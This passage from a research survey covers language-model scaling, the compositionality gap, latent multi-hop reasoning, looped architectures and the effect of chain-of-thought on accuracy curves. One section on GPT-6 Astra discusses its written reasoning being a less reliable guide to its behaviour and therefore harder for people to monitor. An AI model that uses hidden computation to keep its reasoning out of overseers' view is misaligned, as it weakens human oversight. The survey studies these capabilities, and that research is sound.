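Plotting performance against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token during training, removes some of the differences between models. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

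On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of those four, MMLU and the Chinese benchmark C-Eval, consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The other two, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it, consist of word problems that take several steps. The exam benchmarks still rose above chance at about the same loss when Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

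If the number of steps determined the threshold, the word problems should have started to improve at a lower loss than the exams, many of which mainly test knowledge. Du and colleagues suggest that these four benchmarks are harder than the other eight. Their result counts against depth as the only cause of a late rise, but the word problems and exams also differ in other ways. The models wrote out their working on the word problems, which may have made the steps easier. Guessing also gives a score of 25% on MMLU and almost zero on GSM8K, which makes early progress harder to see on the exams.

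The OPT models in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy on the six breakthrough tasks increased greatly once validation perplexity fell below 8, or a loss of about 2.1. The match with 2.2 could be a coincidence, because the two projects used different text and different tokenizers, and loss depends on both.

### What a proper test would need

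In 2022, Wei and colleagues proposed building a synthetic task from several sub-tasks to see how each improves with scale and what happens when they are combined. A test of depth would need versions of this task that differ in the length of their longest chain of dependent steps but match in wording, answer length, chance of guessing correctly and total number of operations. The shallow versions would need side calculations to match the number of operations in the deeper ones. Researchers would also have to test each step separately, with correct inputs, and check that models do not use shortcuts.

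The models should come from one family, trained on the same data, with sizes close enough together that several models score between 10% and 90% accuracy. Each size needs many seeds, so that a jump in one run is not mistaken for a property of the task. The tests need thousands of questions to detect rare successes.

A wide range of depths would help because the effects may be small. Going from one step to eight would not change the transition width if step loss follows a power law. It would cut the width by 27% if step accuracy follows a logistic curve, and by 70% if step accuracy rises linearly to 100%. Researchers could predict which of these to expect by measuring the step curves before they test full chains.

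The closest experiments each meet only some of these conditions. Yao and colleagues varied the number of hops but used too few dataset sizes to measure the widths. Liu and Ran tested only three model sizes and chains of at most three operations. Zhao and colleagues trained enough seeds to separate chance variation from the effect of scale, but tested addition at only one length. Liu and colleagues tracked performance on tasks and their parts, but did not measure how steeply either improved.

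## The compositionality gap as models grow

With factual questions, a researcher can test each hop separately before asking the combined question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) did this with 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones. Among combined questions whose parts a model answers correctly, the compositionality gap is the share it gets wrong. Here it was 8 out of 20, or 40%.

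Errors on single steps cannot explain this gap, because step accuracy was 100% and p<sup>k</sup> therefore predicts 100% on the combined questions too. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The size of the gap is only a rough estimate because there were so few chains. When the researchers worded the combined questions differently, the same model got 14 right, a gap of 30%.

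### Three predictions for two-hop questions

Let q be the share of questions for which a model knows both facts, and g the compositionality gap. Leaving aside lucky guesses, two-hop accuracy is

$$Q=q\,(1-g)$$

If the two hops are equally hard and their errors are independent, q = p². The table shows this for five imaginary models of increasing size. In the last column, the gap is 90% for the first three models and 10% for the other two.

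| Step accuracy (%) | No gap (%) | Fixed gap of 40% (%) | Gap that closes suddenly (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| 70 | 49 | 29 | 5 |
| 80 | 64 | 38 | 6 |
| 90 | 81 | 49 | 73 |
| 95 | 90 | 54 | 81 |

A fixed gap lowers every point on the accuracy curve by the same proportion. With a 40% gap, accuracy levels off at 60% however well the model knows the individual facts, but the gap adds no jump. Only a gap that closes over a narrow range of model sizes produces a jump that could not be predicted from single-hop accuracy.

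Gaps are hard to compare across model sizes because each model's gap covers only the questions whose parts that model knows. Suppose a small model knows both facts needed for 100 familiar questions and answers 60 of them correctly. A larger model knows the facts for those questions and for another 100 obscure ones, and it correctly answers 80 of the familiar questions and 40 of the obscure ones. Its gap is still 40%, although it answers 20 more of the familiar questions than the small model does.

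### GPT-3 and the first measurements

The term "compositionality gap" comes from *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), that study tested the GPT-3 family with two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. Its main finding, as summarised in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), was that larger models improved faster on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones, and the gap did not shrink.

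The ratio between the two scores did not improve as GPT-3 grew, which matches the fixed gap in the table. This is stronger evidence of a gap than slower progress on two-hop questions, because even with no gap, two-hop accuracy would be p², which rises more slowly than p until p reaches 50%. Up to 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did not suddenly become good at combining facts it could state correctly on their own.

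Press and colleagues also introduced self-ask prompting, in which a model writes out follow-up questions and answers them before answering the original one. This narrows the gap, but it puts the bridge entity into the text, so the model no longer has to carry it internally from one hop to the next. Karmim and colleagues therefore class it with methods that move composition outside the network.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 is several generations old. But they raised the question of why larger models learned more facts without getting better at combining them.

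### The first hop improves and the second does not

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues examined the internals of the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this prompt, a model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother's name.

To test the first hop, the researchers checked whether the model's internal state pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the prompt mentioned "Superstition" than when it mentioned another song, such as "Thriller". This would happen half the time by chance. In each model's best layer, it happened for 71% of prompts at 7 billion parameters, 72% at 13 billion and 78% at 70 billion. When they changed the relation instead of the song, the rates were 63%, 64% and 76%.

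For the second hop, they nudged the internal state to point more strongly to Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the prompt named him directly. This happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts at the three sizes, so the larger models did no better. The number of prompt types with a rate above 80% fell from ten to five.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why the gap stayed constant in GPT-3. If larger models get better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it, they will learn more facts without combining a larger share of them. This would also match the results from the small transformers that learned the second lookup long after the first.

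However, the test measures internal signals, not whether the answers are correct. A model that already recalls Stevie Wonder strongly may gain little when that recall is strengthened further, so a flat rate does not prove that larger models are no better at using it. The test also follows only one possible route to the answer, and the largest of the three models is only ten times the size of the smallest.

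### Removing the shortcuts

Measured gaps also depend heavily on the kind of question. In a later test by Yang and colleagues, which excluded questions with shortcuts, the best models had a gap of about 20% when the bridge entity was a country and about 95% when it was a year. The same models would have a gap of about 57% on a test with equal numbers of country and year questions, and about 39% on a test with three times as many country questions as year questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also describes two-hop failures as unstable across domains and settings. Gaps measured on different datasets are therefore weak evidence of which model is better, and claims about scale require comparisons that use the same questions.

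Invented facts offer tighter control because they cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains, each linking a fictional person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on all the individual facts, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243.

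The models recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models also assigned the right answer about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question. The compositionality gap was therefore practically 100%, even by a measure that would have shown partial progress.

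Facts being stored in the wrong layers cannot fully explain the failure. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs of facts would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should have been around 50%. When Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, the model still failed. Training it to represent the bridge entity internally did not help either.

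The results changed when one of the two facts was real. Llama 3 8B learned only the first hops, for example that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked about real attributes of that language, such as its creator. The model got over 99% of the first hops right and about 65% of the second hops. Multiplying these rates predicts about 64% accuracy on the combined questions, but the model scored about 20%. If all its correct answers came from questions whose parts it knew, the compositionality gap was roughly 70%.

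This is good evidence that the model can combine two facts internally, because it could not have seen a fictional person together with the creator of Scala. Balesni and colleagues do not know why one real fact makes such a difference, but they suspect that the failures occur because a model learns a bridge entity separately as the output of one fact and as the input to another. Real entities such as Scala appeared in many contexts during pretraining, probably often in both roles, while the invented spouses did not. This explanation would also fit the small-transformer experiments, where networks could not chain facts that had never appeared in a composed example.

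The invented facts may also make models look less capable than they are. Each fictional spouse appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop fact, and the small transformers needed a much higher ratio of two-hop to single facts to learn to combine them. Models succeeded on entirely invented chains when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts share a training document, though, a model may learn a direct link from the person to the city instead of combining the facts.

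Balesni and colleagues leave open how latent two-hop reasoning changes with scale. On real facts, they found that the benefit of writing out steps might be shrinking in larger models, but they could not rule out that those models had memorised more of the answers.

### A gradual decline in newer model families

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap across two families of open models. Their 18 tasks include finding the birth year of a book's author, translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the model had to answer immediately. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations whose parts it knew. Across tasks, the share of questions whose parts it knew did not correlate with the share it could combine.

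The comparison uses 400 questions pooled from four of the tasks. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The improvements became smaller at each step up in size, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

This decline is very gradual. The success rate on combinations with known parts rose from 28% to 61% in Llama 3 and from 26% to 51% in OLMo 2. If a power law connects the endpoints, a full rise from 10% to 90% would take more than eight orders of magnitude in model size for Llama 3 and almost seven for OLMo 2. Even excluding the flat stretch above 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 would need about six. By the same method, the rise took about one order of magnitude for Qwen3 models solving word problems with Lean programs.

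The flat stretch from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters is less certain. The larger model had additional training to follow instructions, so it differed from the smaller one in more than size. If each model knew both parts of about 250 questions, the difference between their gaps would have a standard error of about four points. Up to 70 billion parameters, the gap had been falling by about 18 points per tenfold increase in size, and at that pace it would have fallen another 14 points by 405 billion. The decline therefore probably slowed, but the gap may still have fallen by a few points.

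Two other large models had similar gaps, 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models from the same developers had smaller gaps, 18% for o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. But they could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before answering, so these results do not show that they are better at combining facts internally.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked at how Llama 3 3B found its correct answers. On some tasks, they could detect the intermediate result in the middle layers, for example an English antonym before its Spanish translation. On others, such as going from a film to its director's year of birth, they found no sign of the intermediate result, the director. The model seemed to go directly from film to year, in which case it answered a two-hop question in a single step.

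Across tasks, these internal signs were only weakly related to accuracy. A larger model could therefore narrow the gap by learning more direct associations, without getting better at chaining. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not filter out questions with shortcuts, so their curves measure how often models answer composed questions correctly, but not how the models reach those answers.

### Three and four hops

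Direct associations are less likely to help with longer and more unusual chains. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) builds such chains from real facts. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The facts in each chain are barely related, so the combination is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Always choosing the most common answer would score less than 5%.

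| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These filler tokens contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

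Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly but fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions, a worse two-hop score than the older Opus 4's. Its compositionality gap was therefore about 70% or more, about as large as that of the smallest Llama 3 model on Khandelwal and Pavlick's easier questions.

We can use these scores to test a different version of the product formula. A two-hop question requires the model to pass on one bridge entity, and a three-hop question requires it to pass on two. If Gemini 3 Pro passes on each one correctly 60% of the time, it should get 36% of three-hop questions right, and it got 34%. Without filler tokens, the prediction is 21% and the result was 18%. Errors in passing on bridge entities may therefore compound, even when errors in recalling facts are rare.

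At four hops, this version fails too. It predicts 22% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, but every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. The four-hop questions may have been harder in other ways, or the models may have run out of layers before they could look up the last fact. Either way, extrapolating from two and three hops would predict too early an onset for four.

Two further tests suggest that the difficulty lies in using a result the model has just computed to look up the next fact. Models were better at recalling several unrelated numbers and adding them than at chaining the same number of facts, so the number of facts alone does not explain the failures. Opus 4.5 also did much better when the prompt repeated the question and included tables of all the relevant facts than when it had to recall them, answering every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the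 four-hop ones.

The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimated a chance of slightly under 10% that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

### GPT-6 Astra without written steps

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-hop questions, telling both models to answer immediately. He wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

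One group of prompts adds one hop at a time to the same question. The shortest version names a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. The second version describes the city by its position on a river instead of naming it, the third describes the river by another city on it, and the fourth describes that other city as a famous person's birthplace.

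| Version of the question | Samples per model | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names the capital | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Describes the capital by its river | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Describes the river by another city | 50 | 62 | 4 |
| Describes that city by a person born there | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Because all four versions end with the same steps, Astra's failures on the longer ones must come from the added hops. Adding the second city made little difference (70% and 62% are too close to tell apart with 50 samples each). Adding the birthplace cut accuracy to a third, although the birthplace of a very famous person should be one of the easiest facts in the chain. This looks more like a limit on the number of hops than a difficulty with rare facts, but the evidence comes from only one question.

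Sol's results are harder to interpret because it got even the shortest version right only 30% of the time. It may have lacked one of the facts or failed to count the letters. Measuring the compositionality gap properly requires separate scores for each hop.

Subramani describes the test as unsystematic, and he chose the prompts in his main table because he found them instructive. He also warns that the number of hops in his charts may be off by one. Running a prompt 50 times gives a good estimate for that prompt but does not show how a model would do on other questions of the same length. His rough summary is that Astra can handle four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. A difference as large as 100% versus 30% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact limits could easily change with different questions.

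### Whether looping explains Astra's results

Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it runs some of its layers more than once. Repeating layers would give Astra several chances to retrieve a fact stored in its early layers, and could also let it pass on much more information between rounds than a single written word can carry. This explanation is plausible, because Kohli and colleagues found that small looped networks learned to combine facts that ordinary networks could not.

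The claim that Astra is looped comes from a report in The Information. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says that report likened OpenAI's approach to a published recurrent-depth design. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not discuss the model's architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised The Information's report as alarmist and said the company had limited its use of looping. OpenAI's researchers therefore appear to accept that Astra uses some looping but dispute how much it matters.

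OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than Sol's was. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed this to greater intelligence rather than "architecture changes". His comment was about how well people can monitor the model, not its accuracy on multi-hop questions. Subramani finds the explanation unsatisfying because a more intelligent model still needs some mechanism to carry out more hidden steps.

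Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, so a larger model without loops could have the same effect. For multi-hop questions, looping also lets one stored copy of a fact serve every hop, but a larger model has more room for extra copies. Astra's advantage over Sol could therefore come from looping, size, different training data or a combination of these, and the published scores cannot show which.

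### Decline, plateau or jump

Within a model family, the evidence suggests that the gap shrinks slowly as models grow, though this decline probably weakens in the largest models. The constant gap in GPT-3 does not necessarily contradict this, because Press and colleagues used different questions and gave them to the models in long form rather than as short examples to continue. Larger models also know more obscure facts, which can hide progress on familiar ones. In 2026, Karmim and colleagues described the gap as robust to model scale. This is right in the sense that larger models still have a gap, but results from the newer families do not show that it stays the same size.

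None of these model families shows the sudden closing of the gap described in the last column of the first table. A jump could still have been missed, because pooling several tasks smooths the curve and the tested model sizes are far apart. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, the combined success rates are already over 25% in the smallest models, so most of the initial rise occurs in models smaller than those Khandelwal and Pavlick tested.

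The larger gains came between model generations. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, accuracy rose from under 10% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Astra did much better than Sol on Subramani's longer chains. The developers have not published the models' sizes, and they changed other things besides size, so even a large difference between two models cannot show that accuracy improves abruptly with scale.

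Scale alone probably doesn't explain all of it. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, and Karmim and colleagues' larger models did no better than their smaller ones on people who had never appeared in a chain during training. Design and training data can determine whether a small network learns to combine facts at all. To find out how much they contribute in a large one, a developer would have to train looped and ordinary models on the same data at several sizes and test them on the same two-, three- and four-hop questions.

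## How chain-of-thought changes the curve

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. For example, a model that writes "Denmark" before naming the capital of Hamlet's country has only one lookup left. Writing the steps affects scaling curves because the model no longer has to complete every step internally.

### One deep computation or several shallow ones

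A transformer runs through all its layers for each token it writes. When it answers immediately, all the dependent steps have to fit into those layers, one after another. When it writes a step out, the result becomes part of the input, so the model can use it from the first layer when computing the next token. The number of layers then limits how difficult each step can be, but not how many steps the chain can have. Errors can still compound, because a wrong step also becomes input for the next.

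Suppose each step takes three layers, and a model is equally accurate on a step whether or not it writes the result down. A 12-layer network can complete at most four steps internally, so it always fails on an eight-step problem if it answers directly. If it writes out each step and gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves 43% of these problems (0.9<sup>8</sup>). The table extends this example to four imaginary models.

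| Layers | Step accuracy (%) | 8 steps, direct (%) | 8 steps, written (%) | 32 steps, direct (%) | 32 steps, written (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 70 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 90 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 3 |
| 24 | 97 | 78 | 78 | 0 | 38 |
| 48 | 99 | 92 | 92 | 0 | 72 |

On the eight-step problem, writing out the steps makes the rise begin earlier and spreads it over more models. The largest gain from one model to the next is 37 percentage points, compared with 78 for direct answers. On the 32-step problem, a model would need 96 layers to answer directly, so the curve for direct answers stays at zero, while the curve with written steps climbs to 72%. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but anyone who tested only these four models could conclude that written steps make a flat curve rise abruptly.

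Written steps can therefore make the rise start earlier, make it steeper, or make it smoother, with fewer bends on the log(−log Q) plot. These effects can occur together.

As earlier sections described, some real networks can follow a chain using fewer than three layers per step, or avoid it with a shortcut. Their direct answers would be less limited than in this example.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the content and position of the written steps matter. One task was to join the last letters of two words ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, got 5.8% right when it answered directly and 77.5% when it wrote the steps first. It got 7.2% when it wrote a row of dots before the answer, and 0% when it wrote the steps after the answer. On GSM8K, too, only steps written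 before the answer clearly helped.

This fits the explanation that the model uses its written intermediate answers as input. Dots do not record those answers, although similar filler tokens did help Gemini 3 Pro with multi-hop questions.

### The scaling curves of 2022

Wei and colleagues compared answering directly with writing out reasoning first in several model families, without further training. For most word problems, the prompt contained eight solved examples, either with answers alone or with written reasoning before each answer. The table shows results for the three PaLM models. SingleOp contains one-step word problems, and MultiArith contains word problems with several steps.

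| Task | Answer | 8 billion (%) | 62 billion (%) | 540 billion (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | Direct | 4.9 | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| GSM8K | Written steps | 4.1 | 29.9 | 56.9 |
| SingleOp | Direct | 41.8 | 87.9 | 94.1 |
| SingleOp | Written steps | 46.6 | 85.6 | 94.1 |
| MultiArith | Direct | 4.2 | 7.3 | 42.2 |
| MultiArith | Written steps | 15.8 | 73.7 | 94.7 |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped most where direct-answer accuracy was low and rose slowly with scale. It made little difference on SingleOp, whose problems take only one step. GPT-3 followed the same pattern. Its largest model improved from 15.6% to 46.9% on GSM8K and from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, but got slightly worse on SingleOp.

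*Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun et al., 2022) reports that on some difficult BIG-bench tasks, performance stayed flat as model size increased when models answered directly, but rose when they wrote out their steps.

These results seem to contradict the idea that dividing a problem into steps should smooth its curve. On GSM8K, a power law through the smallest and largest PaLM models gives a transition width of about ten decades for direct answers and 3.3 for chain-of-thought answers. The chain-of-thought curve is much steeper, but the direct curve had barely started to rise and might also have become steep with much larger models.

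On MultiArith, PaLM's curve rose earlier and more steeply with chain-of-thought than with direct answers, yet it came closer to an ordinary power law. On the log(−log Q) plot, the downward slope between neighbouring models went from 0.09 to 0.51 for direct answers, which is a sharp bend. With chain-of-thought, it went from 0.88 to 0.80, which is nearly a straight line.

The product formula also predicted PaLM's scores much better when the models wrote out their steps. If a typical MultiArith problem takes two operations, squaring the SingleOp score should roughly predict the MultiArith score. With written steps, the formula predicts 22%, 73% and 89% for the three PaLM models, close to the observed 16%, 74% and 95%. With direct answers, it predicts 17%, 77% and 89%, far above the observed 4%, 7% and 42%. PaLM could often do the individual operations but often failed to combine them without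 writing out the steps. The match with written steps is looser for the two largest LaMDA models, which scored 32% and 45% against predictions of 17% and 58%.

With chain-of-thought prompting, improvement was not clearly more abrupt on multi-step problems than on one-step problems. Power laws fitted to the two smaller PaLM models give widths of about 1.5 decades for MultiArith (multi-step) and 1.7 for SingleOp (one-step). Including the largest model changes the widths to 1.6 and 2.2 decades, which is a larger gap, but that model's scores are so close to the maximum that a few unusually difficult or flawed questions could account for the difference.

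Wei and colleagues tested the last-letter task on names of two, three and four words, so the results can be compared across lengths. All the examples in the prompt had two words.

| Words | 8 billion, written (%) | 62 billion, written (%) | 540 billion, written (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 18 | 85 | 99 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 95 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 13 | 63 |

Direct answers scored below 8% on two-word names and failed on longer ones. When the models wrote out their steps, each added word delayed the rise in accuracy. Fitting a power law to the two models that span most of each rise gives widths of about 1.2, 1.3 and 2.0 decades for two, three and four words, so accuracy improved least abruptly on the longest names.

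But the longer names also exceeded the length of those in the examples, and the models may have had trouble continuing the pattern that far. The letters also do not depend on one another, so the task varies the number of steps more than compositional depth.

### Why small models gained little

Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought as an emergent ability that improves performance only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Below 10 billion, it usually made performance worse. But the threshold varied more in their results than this description suggests. On MultiArith, chain-of-thought raised PaLM's score by 66 percentage points at 62 billion parameters and by almost 12 at 8 billion.

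LaMDA's curve on MultiArith was more abrupt. With written steps, accuracy was 1.5%, 1.8% and 2.4% for models with 0.4, 2 and 8 billion parameters, then 32.4% with 68 billion and 44.9% with 137 billion. With direct answers, accuracy stayed between 5% and 9% at all five sizes, so written steps lowered accuracy in the three smaller models and raised it sharply in the two larger ones.

Writing out steps can make a weak model less accurate on one-step problems. GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters solved 13.5% of SingleOp problems when it answered directly but only 3.9% when it wrote out steps. These problems have no chain of steps that could exceed the model's depth, so writing mainly gave the model more opportunities to make mistakes.

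Wei and colleagues found that small models failed to apply a demonstrated procedure to new symbols, were poor at arithmetic, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer the researchers could extract. A model might therefore have enough layers to compute every step and still fail to write a usable chain of thought.

To measure how much arithmetic errors mattered, the researchers used a program to recalculate the equations in each written solution. On MAWPS, the collection that includes SingleOp and MultiArith, this raised accuracy from 19.1% to 42.7% for UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters. Many of UL2's failures therefore came from calculation rather than from choosing the wrong operations. PaLM with 540 billion parameters gained only 0.2 points because it was already at 93.3%.

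Larger models also interpreted the problems more accurately. The researchers read 45 wrong solutions from PaLM 62B, of which 20 misinterpreted the question, 18 left out steps and seven had other errors. PaLM 540B corrected many errors of each kind. For example, the smaller model multiplied four feet of wire by six inches to get 24 pieces, while the larger one converted the feet to inches before dividing and got eight.

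These weaknesses help explain why the 2022 curves looked abrupt. Writing out steps removed the limit on how many a model could chain, but small models could not yet write them reliably. Written reasoning helped only once several abilities were in place, and the benefit then grew quickly.

### Early composition in a small network

If those missing abilities caused the late rise, even a tiny model should gain from written steps if its training provides everything else it needs. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, trained networks on an artificial world of 30 objects and ten functions, each mapping one object to another. Short random programs generated the training documents by applying these functions in different combinations. The networks had 2 to 12 layers and 14 to 85 million parameters.

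In the test, a prompt gave examples of two functions applied in succession, and the network had to work out the pattern and apply it to a new object. For direct answers, the examples showed only the starting object and the result. For step-by-step answers, they also showed the intermediate object, and the network had to produce both that object and the result.

With written steps, even the two-layer network learned to combine the functions, soon after it learned to apply a single function. When the two functions had never appeared in the same training program, no network could combine them directly, but networks of all sizes could with written steps. Giving the intermediate object after the answer helped only the larger networks, and it helped less than giving it first.

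Hahn and Goyal found that the lower layers of the three-layer network worked out the structure of the prompt, and the top layer attended to earlier places where the same operation had occurred. When the network writes the intermediate object, it can compose two functions by using this method once for each, without needing a new and deeper operation.

Their theory gives a second reason for the benefit, which has nothing to do with layers. It considers an ideal predictor with unlimited data and capacity that has to infer a function φ from a growing number of examples. The total number of errors it makes along the way is at most of the order of

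$$R_n+D[\tau_\phi]$$

where D[τ<sub>φ</sub>] measures the length of the shortest suitable description of the function in the language that generated the training text, and R<sub>n</sub> measures how complicated it is to describe n repetitions. For direct answers, the description has to cover the composed function. With written steps, the predictor can infer each function separately, so the bound for each step contains the description of only one function. This second bound holds on average over all possible choices of the other function, rather than for every pair.

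A network that answers without written steps may fail because it cannot compute the composition, because it cannot tell from the examples which composition to compute, or both, so the experiment does not isolate the layer limit. The experiment does show that written steps can help without billions of parameters when the training data has the right structure. But this training data was far more repetitive than ordinary text, so we cannot infer from a 14-million-parameter network how large a general language model would need to be.

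Written steps still worked for compositions of three and four functions, while direct answers failed in networks of every size. This experiment comes close to the comparison needed to measure the effect of depth, because it tests both kinds of answer in one model family at several depths. But direct accuracy never rose at the greater depths, so there is no transition width to compare with that of the written-step curve.

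### More attempts and a steeper slope

A model can also use written reasoning to try a step again. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, proved that this can make accuracy rise more steeply with model size. If r is a model's chance of succeeding at a skill in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in t attempts is

$$S=1-(1-r)^t$$

and the slope of accuracy against the number of parameters N is

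$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial N}=t(1-r)^{t-1}\frac{dr}{dN}$$

When the chance r of success in a single attempt is small, the slope increases with the number of attempts t until t reaches 1/r − 1. If a model succeeds in 1% of single attempts, 99 attempts make the slope about 37 times as steep. If it succeeds half the time, extra attempts raise accuracy but do not steepen the slope. The theorem assumes that r increases with model size and is the same for every attempt, and that one success is enough.

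Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call t the reasoning depth, but it is almost the opposite of compositional depth, because adding attempts makes success more likely while adding steps to a chain makes it less likely.

Repeated attempts can also make the curve steeper at a given model size without narrowing the transition. If −ln(1 − r) grows as N<sup>b</sup>, making t attempts moves the whole curve to models smaller by a factor of t<sup>1/b</sup> without changing its shape. The slope at a given size increases because that size now lies on the rising part of the curve. With power-law steps, a longer chain moves the curve in the opposite direction, to larger models.

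The same theory includes tasks with m required steps, where a model can retry a failed step without losing earlier progress. If it has exactly m attempts in total, its accuracy is p<sup>m</sup>, where p is its accuracy on each step. Spare attempts raise this a great deal. With a step accuracy of 80%, a model completes ten steps 11% of the time in ten attempts, but 94% of the time in 15.

Repairs can also make deeper tasks improve more abruptly. Suppose a model always has one and a half times as many attempts as steps, and the step loss, −ln p, falls as N<sup>−a</sup>. In natural-logarithm units, the transition width is about 2.0/a for two steps, 1.1/a for ten and 0.4/a for 100. Without spare attempts, it would be 3.08/a at every depth. On a long task, the share of successful attempts stays close to p, so the model nearly always finishes when p is well above two-thirds and nearly always runs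 out of attempts when p is well below it. On a short task, the share varies more by chance, which widens the transition.

This is one of the clearer ways depth could sharpen a curve, but it requires the model to notice and repair every failed step. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, asking models to check their work had mixed results. If a model seldom notices its mistakes, its accuracy will stay closer to p<sup>m</sup>. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reproduced the general trend in published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics competition, but they chose their parameters for plausibility, and the comparison does not test whether deeper tasks improve more abruptly.

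### Choosing how many steps to write

The calculations so far fix the number of written steps, but a model can divide the same problem into a few large steps or many small ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a formula from Wu and colleagues in which smaller steps are easier to answer, but each one adds a risk of asking the wrong sub-question. Suppose this risk is 2% per step, and the risk of answering a step wrongly is 80% divided by the number of steps. Accuracy is 20% with one step, peaks at 38% with four or five, and falls to 24% with thirty.

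The best number of written steps may fall as models grow, because a larger model captures more of a task's structure internally (*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, 2026). This could make a scaling curve steeper, since accuracy per step rises while the number of steps falls. A small model that needs ten steps, with 90% accuracy on each, would solve 35% of problems. A larger model with 97% accuracy per step would solve 74% in ten steps, but 86% if it needed only five.

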